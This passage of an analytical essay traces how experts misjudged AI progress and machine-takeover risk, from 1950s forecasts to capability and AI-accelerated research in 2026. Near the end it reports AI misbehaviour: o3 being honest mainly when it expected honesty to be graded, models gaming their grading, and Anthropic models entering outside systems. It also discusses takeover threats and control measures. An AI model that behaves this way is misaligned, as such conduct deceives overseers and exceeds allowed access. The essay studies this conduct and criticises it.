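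### The quotation in *Life*

Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast in the table. Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* that Minsky had told him a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away and would reach genius level a few months later.

Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt this. Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and later called it "made up". Darrach's article was about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, but he misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the staff had never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computers throughout his visit.

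Minsky remembered being a "realist" at the time and agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this range dates from 1981. In 1967 Minsky had written that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". So Darrach probably exaggerated Minsky's real optimism, perhaps by about twenty years.

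Simon has also been quoted out of context, though less seriously. Writers often quote his 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Simon therefore expected people to still have work, but his claim about what machines would be able to do was clear and had failed by 1980.

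### What other researchers expected

Most early publications in the field contain no forecast of its progress, so the famous predictions come from a few unusually confident men. The earliest survey that Muehlhauser knows of dates from 1972. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent later than that. The first two groups were wrong, because in 2022, fifty years after the survey, the best systems still fell well short of an adult's general abilities. The largest group has not been wrong so far. But the survey came after several disappointments, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would have answered in 1960.

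J. C. R. Licklider, who later explained why the missile defence program would be late, was already cautious about predicting machine progress in 1960. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider estimated that this left about five years to develop a partnership between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

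Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closest to describing what eventually worked. In a panel discussion in 1961, he suggested that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might require a new type of computer, in which only groups of components, not single ones, have functions that are easy to describe. This fairly describes the artificial neural networks behind today's language models, although these run on digital computers. Two years later he correctly predicted that imitating nerve cells would produce no spectacular results for another decade or two.

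Shannon also thought forecasts are usually far too conservative, because people extend the past along a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. His explanation fits the people who calculated what an artificial brain would need, though Simon's deadlines are a poor example of it.

### Why the vacuum-tube estimates failed

Sceptics seldom gave dates. They named a size, a price or a feat that seemed to put the thinking machine out of reach.

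| Sceptic | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A critic of brain-sized machines | 1954 | One would overfill the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to power and cool it | None | A phone chip now has more than ten billion transistors |
| Estimators cited by Burck | 1964 | Copying the brain's cells and connections would cost over $1 quintillion | None | Wrong even at the prices it assumed |
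| A discussant | Mid-century | Machines will think when one proves Fermat's last theorem | None | A person proved it in 1994; AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Digital computers will fail at ordinary language and make little progress in chess | None | Wrong on both |

The Niagara estimate was reasonable for a machine made of vacuum tubes. ENIAC had about 18,000 tubes and drew roughly 150 kilowatts, or about 8 watts per tube. At that rate, ten billion tubes, one for each brain cell by the estimates of the time, would draw about 80 gigawatts, more than ten times what the power stations at Niagara produce. Nearly all of that power would turn into heat. If a tube lasted 10,000 hours on average, a million would fail every hour.

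The calculation fails because it assumes that computers would always use tubes. Bell Laboratories had demonstrated the transistor in 1947, and it does the same switching with far less power. Manufacturers were building computers from transistors by the end of the 1950s, and they then learned to put many transistors on one piece of silicon. A phone chip with more than ten billion transistors now runs on a few watts.

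Prices fell too. Even with its arithmetic corrected, the quintillion-dollar estimate rests on a price of at least a cent per part. A transistor on a phone chip now costs less than a millionth of a cent, so a trillion of them cost less than $10,000. If a price halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of 16 in a decade and by a factor of more than 16 million in sixty years. An estimate based on today's price would therefore be roughly right for next year's machines but far too high for those built two generations from now.

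Cheap parts would not be enough to make a brain, however. A transistor is much simpler than a nerve cell, and the brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, not ten billion. Shannon wrote in 1963 that even if he had all the components, he would not know how to connect them. Samuel had already made this objection, which was much stronger than the one about cost. Forecasters who looked only at hardware could also be too optimistic. Muehlhauser's collection contains just three individual forecasts of human-level machines between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power until it matched a guess about the brain's.

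Some sceptics believed machines had limits that better hardware could not remove. Taube argued that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Muehlhauser replies that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so Taube needed to explain why machines could not do the same, and he does not seem to have done so.

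Muehlhauser is much kinder to Dreyfus. He finds the 1965 report largely correct about the methods of its day, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that when Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer could not do something, Dreyfus meant one programmed with those methods. This defence is half right. Programs built from explicit rules did stall where Dreyfus expected, on language and common sense. But Dreyfus also told researchers that they would need a different kind of computer, and he was wrong about that, since language models run on digital chips.

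### Capability in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He found it "working with Claude", according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a tight limit on how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from a smooth formula. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their subject.

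Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement, and several checking programs written in different languages accepted the proof.

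None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anybody understood it. They can do this safely because a computer can check a proof line by line, but most of the work that people give to machines can't be checked this way.

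The discussant who was waiting for Fermat's last theorem had set a clear milestone of the kind Armer wanted. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem first, but the Riemann hypothesis is a harder test. A strict discussant could still refuse to concede, because Alpöge guided Claude through months of work. That objection is weaker for the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, since, according to Torres, most of them came from a single prompt. No theorem could settle whether a system that proves theorems also thinks.

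Two generations of researchers had predicted much easier achievements decades too early, but this time forecasters were nine years too late. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the Riemann hypothesis, though its attempt had produced another new result. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

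AI is doing less well at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. When a colleague tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

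As of December 2026, no machine meets Good's definition, which requires it to far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. The best models surpass nearly everyone at some activities but do others worse than a competent employee.

### Good's loop so far

Good expected machines to design better machines, so the best present evidence on this process comes from the companies that build AI. METR spent eleven weeks at one of them in the autumn of 2026, examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

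METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of it. On a simple reading, if progress rose from 1 unit a year to 2, AI help supplies about 0.8 of the extra unit, and Anthropic would make about 1.2 units a year without it.

These figures are uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors move faster, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July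 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

A doubled pace could reflect a one-time boost from AI help, after which research continues steadily at the new rate. It could also be the start of an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next one come faster still, as Good supposed. Comparing two periods cannot distinguish these possibilities, although METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The measurements may also get worse just when they matter more, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

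Epoch AI tested whether a machine could invent an improvement by itself, which is closer to what Good had in mind. It chose a recent training technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper to find a method that worked as well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), whose subtitle adds that AI "will claim otherwise", reports that the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computer time.

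This is only one technique, and the comparison puts the machines at a disadvantage. Researchers publish the ideas that worked, and a human given one attempt and the same budget might also have failed to match a successful paper. But the result helps explain how AI can speed up Anthropic's research without being able to take it over. Good's loop is running, but people still choose the questions and judge which results are promising, while the models do more and more of the work in between.

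### What a missed deadline refutes

A forecast such as Simon's combines two claims, that computers can do something and that they will do it by a certain date. If they haven't done it by that date, the forecast was wrong, but the first claim may still be true.

The miss is some evidence that a computer could never become chess champion. Suppose that in 1957 someone was 90 per cent sure that a computer could do it, and thought that if so, there was a 60 per cent chance of its happening by 1967. After the miss, he should have been about 78 per cent sure that it was possible. If he had started at 50 per cent, he should have dropped to about 29. How much the miss should have lowered someone's confidence therefore depended on his other reasons for thinking it possible. Simon's argument that chess is a matter of search was a good reason. Good's reason for expecting an intelligence explosion was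 less complete, because he did not show that the improvements would keep growing.

A claim that machines will *never* do something has no deadline, so it looks correct until a machine does it. Dreyfus's claim about ordinary language looked correct for more than half a century before it failed. By 1985, nearly all the optimists' dates had passed without result, and many of the sceptics' limits still stood. It was fair to conclude from this that the optimists were bad at predicting dates, but not that the sceptics were right about the limits, because only the optimists had said when they could be proved wrong.

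## Why experts misjudged the risk

The experts who dismissed machine takeover were more confident than their reasons justified, and so were many of the people who warned about it. Nobody can simply call the dismissals wrong, because no takeover has happened. Most of these experts also never set a date, so they avoided the embarrassment of the optimists, who missed their deadlines.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it should be trusted only if the expert works in an environment regular enough to be predictable and has learned its regularities through practice with prompt feedback. A chess master meets both conditions. Nobody after 1945 could meet the second for machine takeover, because there were no cases to learn from, so people relied on their experience of other things.

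### What programmers learned from programs

Arthur Samuel had excellent practice in writing programs, and he found out quickly whenever he made a mistake. But he assumed that because he knew how the machine worked, he also knew what it would do, a fallacy Turing had described in 1950.

The programmers who opposed Safeguard also understood the mechanism, but they did not make this error. They reasoned from large programs written by many people, which had failed in ways that none of those people expected, whereas Samuel's own program could do nothing worse than lose a game of checkers. But the programmers' experience misled them too, since Safeguard's computers worked better than they had predicted.

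### The monster and the broom

Burck opened his 1964 article with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines, and treated them as examples of one age-old fear. But the monster turns on its creator, while the apprentice's broom just keeps fetching water. Proving that machines have no will therefore addresses the fear that a machine will rebel, but not the fear that it will keep following an order when it should stop.

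Samuel's refutation of Wiener mostly addressed the fear of a monstrous machine, although a better version of the worry was easy to find. Later in Burck's article, Ulric Neisser said that if machines really thought as people do, "there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men". He worried about letting machines make moral and military decisions because they had no emotions and only shallow motives.

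In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) suggests that some present-day sceptics have met only weak arguments for the danger and so feel justified in dismissing it. That does not explain Samuel's scepticism, since he was replying directly to Wiener's paper. Wiener was partly to blame for the confusion, since he wrote about slaves and genies as well as bottle factories. He also chose an easy opponent when he attributed the belief in obedient machines to the man in the street.

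### Sales and pride

Paul Armer argued that people resisted the idea of machine intelligence because manufacturers did not want to frighten their customers and because it hurt people's pride to think that humans were not the only ones who could think.

At least one manufacturer acknowledged the conflict of interest. Thomas J. Watson Jr. of IBM joined a national commission on automation in 1965 but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company made and sold them.

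Commercial interest explains why a company repeats a reassuring claim better than it explains why an engineer believes it, as Lebedev's example in Moscow suggests. Pride explains Samuel's view even less well, since he cheerfully predicted that machines would outdo people at most mental work. Pride may better explain why Dreyfus's report received the warm welcome that Papert complained about.

Yampolskiy sees both motives today. He compares AI companies to tobacco companies that denied the harm of smoking, and quotes a suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth. But he is a committed advocate, and people who warn of the danger have interests too. Safety researchers get funding because people believe there is a danger, and a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. A motive is a good reason to check an argument, but it does not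 show that the argument is wrong.

### Radars, missiles and software

Experts also tend to assess the part of a system that their training lets them measure. In the 1950s the US government's leading science advisers knew that missile defence would need very fast computers. In *Arguments that Count* (2013), Rebecca Slayton explains that the advisers had no way to analyse the risks of computers, so they used physics to assess the radars and missiles. She uses the term *disciplinary repertoire* for the codified knowledge and mathematical rules that a profession applies to new problems. Advisers could not analyse the risks of complex software with authority until decades later, after computing had become a science.

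*Disciplining Technopolitics* describes the same division in the 1980s debate over President Reagan's plan for missile defence. Physicists analysed idealised systems, while computer experts analysed complex, faulty ones and appealed to common sense. In *The problem of missile defence*, Webber (2014) writes that the administration began to take the computing arguments seriously only in 1985, when a senior software engineer resigned from the programme and warned of catastrophic failure. Programmers had been making similar arguments since 1969 but lacked the authority to be taken seriously.

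An analyst's choice of repertoire can reverse the verdict on missile defence. Cimbala (2014), reviewing Slayton's book, reports her view that missile defences have better prospects as physical systems than they did in the Cold War, because they face fewer missiles, but a harder task as information systems, because the threats are more varied and keep changing.

Slayton explains convincingly why advisers neglected software, but Safeguard's most damaging weakness was a vulnerable radar, which physicists were well able to analyse.

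Machine takeover involved even more fields. Engineers understood programs, officers understood command, and psychologists understood how people come to rely on advice. Johnson and Kobler, an engineer and a psychologist, combined two of these fields by writing together. Yampolskiy says that AI researchers are not automatically experts on AI safety, just as an expert on cement may know little about where to put emergency exits. That is fair, but deferring to safety specialists instead introduces a bias, because people who think the danger is imaginary seldom choose that career.

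### Luck or good organisation

Military planners assumed that a person with authority over a machine controlled it. Sociologists later disagreed about when people in such positions can prevent a disaster.

The pessimists followed Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999) that major accidents are almost inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and trouble in a tightly coupled system spreads before anyone can stop it. Safety devices may make matters worse by adding more parts that can interact, as the Bomarc missile's spare telephone line did.

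The optimists studied organisations with long safety records, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and called them "high-reliability organisations". *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features they credit for this safety, including independent channels of communication, constant training, learning from near-misses, and authority for the people closest to the danger. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimists' theory and Perrow's on American nuclear weapons and largely sided with Perrow.

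In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues observe that readers can take the nuclear near-misses Sagan documented as proof of either luck or robust defences. They find both normal accident theory and high reliability theory too vague to settle which reading is right. Perrow classed nuclear weapons among the most dangerous systems, yet none had detonated by accident in more than sixty years.

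Sixty years without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a system with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year has about a 55 per cent chance of lasting that long without one.

Leveson and colleagues are more persuasive on coupling, which they regard as largely a design choice. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart so that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The optimists studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when flights could be delayed or diverted. Positive control gave nuclear commanders similar slack, but they lost much of it when missiles replaced bombers.

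Even the optimistic theory therefore gives little support to the planners' assumption. It depends on well-practised people who are close to the danger and have learned from earlier mistakes. A president woken to decide on a nuclear launch has the authority to act, but almost none of that practice, closeness to the danger or experience of past mistakes.

### Failures of nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke blamed bad forecasts on two failures. In a *failure of nerve*, experts have the facts they need but will not accept what those facts imply. For instance, the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already available. In a *failure of imagination*, experts reason correctly from what they know but do not allow for discoveries still to come. The philosopher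 Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars, but scientists later did so using the spectroscope.

Both kinds of failure occurred in the debate about computers. The Niagara estimate of 1954 was a failure of nerve, because the transistor already existed. Dreyfus's error was closer to a failure of imagination, since he did not foresee that digital computers would learn language from enormous amounts of text.

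Clarke's diagnosis covers only people who wrongly call something impossible, and he chose his examples from inventions and discoveries that succeeded. Physicists who say that perpetual-motion machines are impossible lack neither nerve nor imagination. The diagnosis also concerns what machines can do rather than whether they are safe. Samuel had plenty of nerve and imagination about the abilities of future computers, but this did not make him more worried.

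Clarke himself also made predictions that were too bold. In an article for a Caltech magazine in about 1970, he wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001 and that society was heading for "full unemployment".

### The job crisis of 1964

Others had already predicted that machines would put most people out of work. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, which included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Robert Heilbroner, sent President Johnson a memorandum. The members argued that *cybernation*, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, would soon produce almost unlimited goods with fewer and fewer workers. They thought a job crisis was imminent and wanted every family to have a right to an adequate income.

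The fear was reasonable at the time. Since the Korean War, unemployment had settled at a higher level after each recession, and it stood at 5.4 per cent in early 1964. Congress set up a commission to investigate, but by the time it reported in February 1966 the rate had fallen to about 4 per cent.

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment rises if output grows more slowly than the combined growth of productivity and the labour force, after allowing for shorter hours. From 1953 to 1960, output grew by 2.4 per cent a year, and another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960, output grew by more than 4.5 per cent a year and unemployment fell, although machines kept improving. The commission also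 rejected complacency, because particular workers were losing their jobs to automation.

The Triple Revolution committee studied the machines closely but gave too little thought to demand. Akst (2013), in *Automation Anxiety*, thinks that many commentators of the time just assumed the trends they saw would continue. Working hours had fallen by a quarter over half a century, and Herman Kahn predicted a four-day week with thirteen weeks of holiday. Heilbroner thought there must be a limit to what people would want to buy. Herbert Simon replied that people, given a little warning, could think of reasonable ways to spend the money.

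The committee had urged the government to act on an immediate crisis, and its forecast of one failed within two years. A defender might say that it was early rather than wrong. Akst cites an estimate that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 per cent for those who had not finished high school. Trade and other changes contributed to this as well as technology.

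A failed warning can also discredit others that have little to do with it. Burck, who called the committee "offbeat", was right about jobs. Readers who noticed this may have trusted his answers to the other two fears more, but the unemployment rate has no bearing on whether machines will outwit people or whether people will stop using their own judgement.

### Why people remember Wiener

Wiener also warned about unemployment, which was his main theme for years. People who admire his foresight today are usually thinking of his 1960 paper, which looks prescient given recent AI systems.

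In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that knowing an outcome distorts people's judgement of how likely it was. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. He first told some of them how the war had supposedly ended. Whichever ending they were given, they rated it as much more likely than people who weren't told an ending did.

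In 1981 Samuel thought events had shown Wiener's later warnings to be largely unjustified. By 2026 many people think the opposite, though the arguments in Wiener's paper are the same.

Selective memory adds to the effect. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings about new technology and 10 come true. If later writers remember 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, nearly half of the remembered warnings will have been right, and experts who give warnings will seem far more reliable than they are.

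Survivorship bias can also make reassurance seem more justified than it was. If one of the false alarms had started a nuclear war, few historians would have survived to write about how well officers usually handled them.

### Old arguments in a new dispute

People still offer many of the old reassurances. Yampolskiy collected dozens of objections to worrying about AI, and several have clear mid-century counterparts.

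| Objection in Yampolskiy's list | Mid-century counterpart |
|---|---|
| People can always turn the machine off | Turing's idea of cutting the power at strategic moments |
| A drive for self-preservation has to be programmed in | Samuel's claim that a machine has only its programmer's intentions |
| There is no obvious path from current AI to general intelligence | Dreyfus's claim that more of the same work would not solve the hard problems |
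| Superintelligence is impossible | Taube's appeal to Gödel's theorem |

Sceptics now have better arguments than these, such as those the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt a new method even after it works. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power. They argue that a machine is dangerous only if people let it act on important things, and they expect people to require it to work well on less important ones first. Even if the machine's aims are imperfect, they argue, engineers can limit its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as they do with other hazardous technology.

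This argument develops two mid-century ideas, the military's claim that delegation is a choice and Burck's claim that competition punishes careless owners. It does not depend on machines being stupid or lacking a will. The 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems support part of the argument, since ordinary security precautions would have prevented them.

The weakest part of the argument is the idea that a machine can prove itself on small tasks. A good record on them is reassuring only if the machine behaves the same way when more is at stake. The late version of o3 was honest mainly when it predicted that honesty would be graded well, so its record would have depended on who was grading it. Slow adoption also offers less protection inside the AI companies, which use their own models as soon as they have them.

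Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI models on human feedback, is far more worried. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *Forbes Australia*. He argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is close to Wiener's point about the war game, but Christiano can cite experiments, whereas Wiener had only an imagined example.

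Unlike most of the sceptics, Christiano has set a date, but three years without incident would not refute him. Suppose someone thinks the risk over that period is equally likely to be 30 per cent or 1 per cent. If nothing happens, they should still think there is about a 41 per cent chance that the higher figure was right.

Forecasting tournaments offer a way to score experts sooner. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected about 13 per cent, but the best model scored 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent. The *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records on other subjects,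 put it at 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.84 on the Olympiad question and the superforecasters scored 0.95, both very poor results.

In the same tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the AI experts. The superforecasters were also more surprised by AI's progress in mathematics. That is a reason to trust their low figure somewhat less, but not a strong one, because someone can underestimate what a machine will be able to do and still be right that people will keep it under control. Moving every predicted date earlier would not reliably correct for the bias either, since it would have made Simon's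 forecasts even worse.
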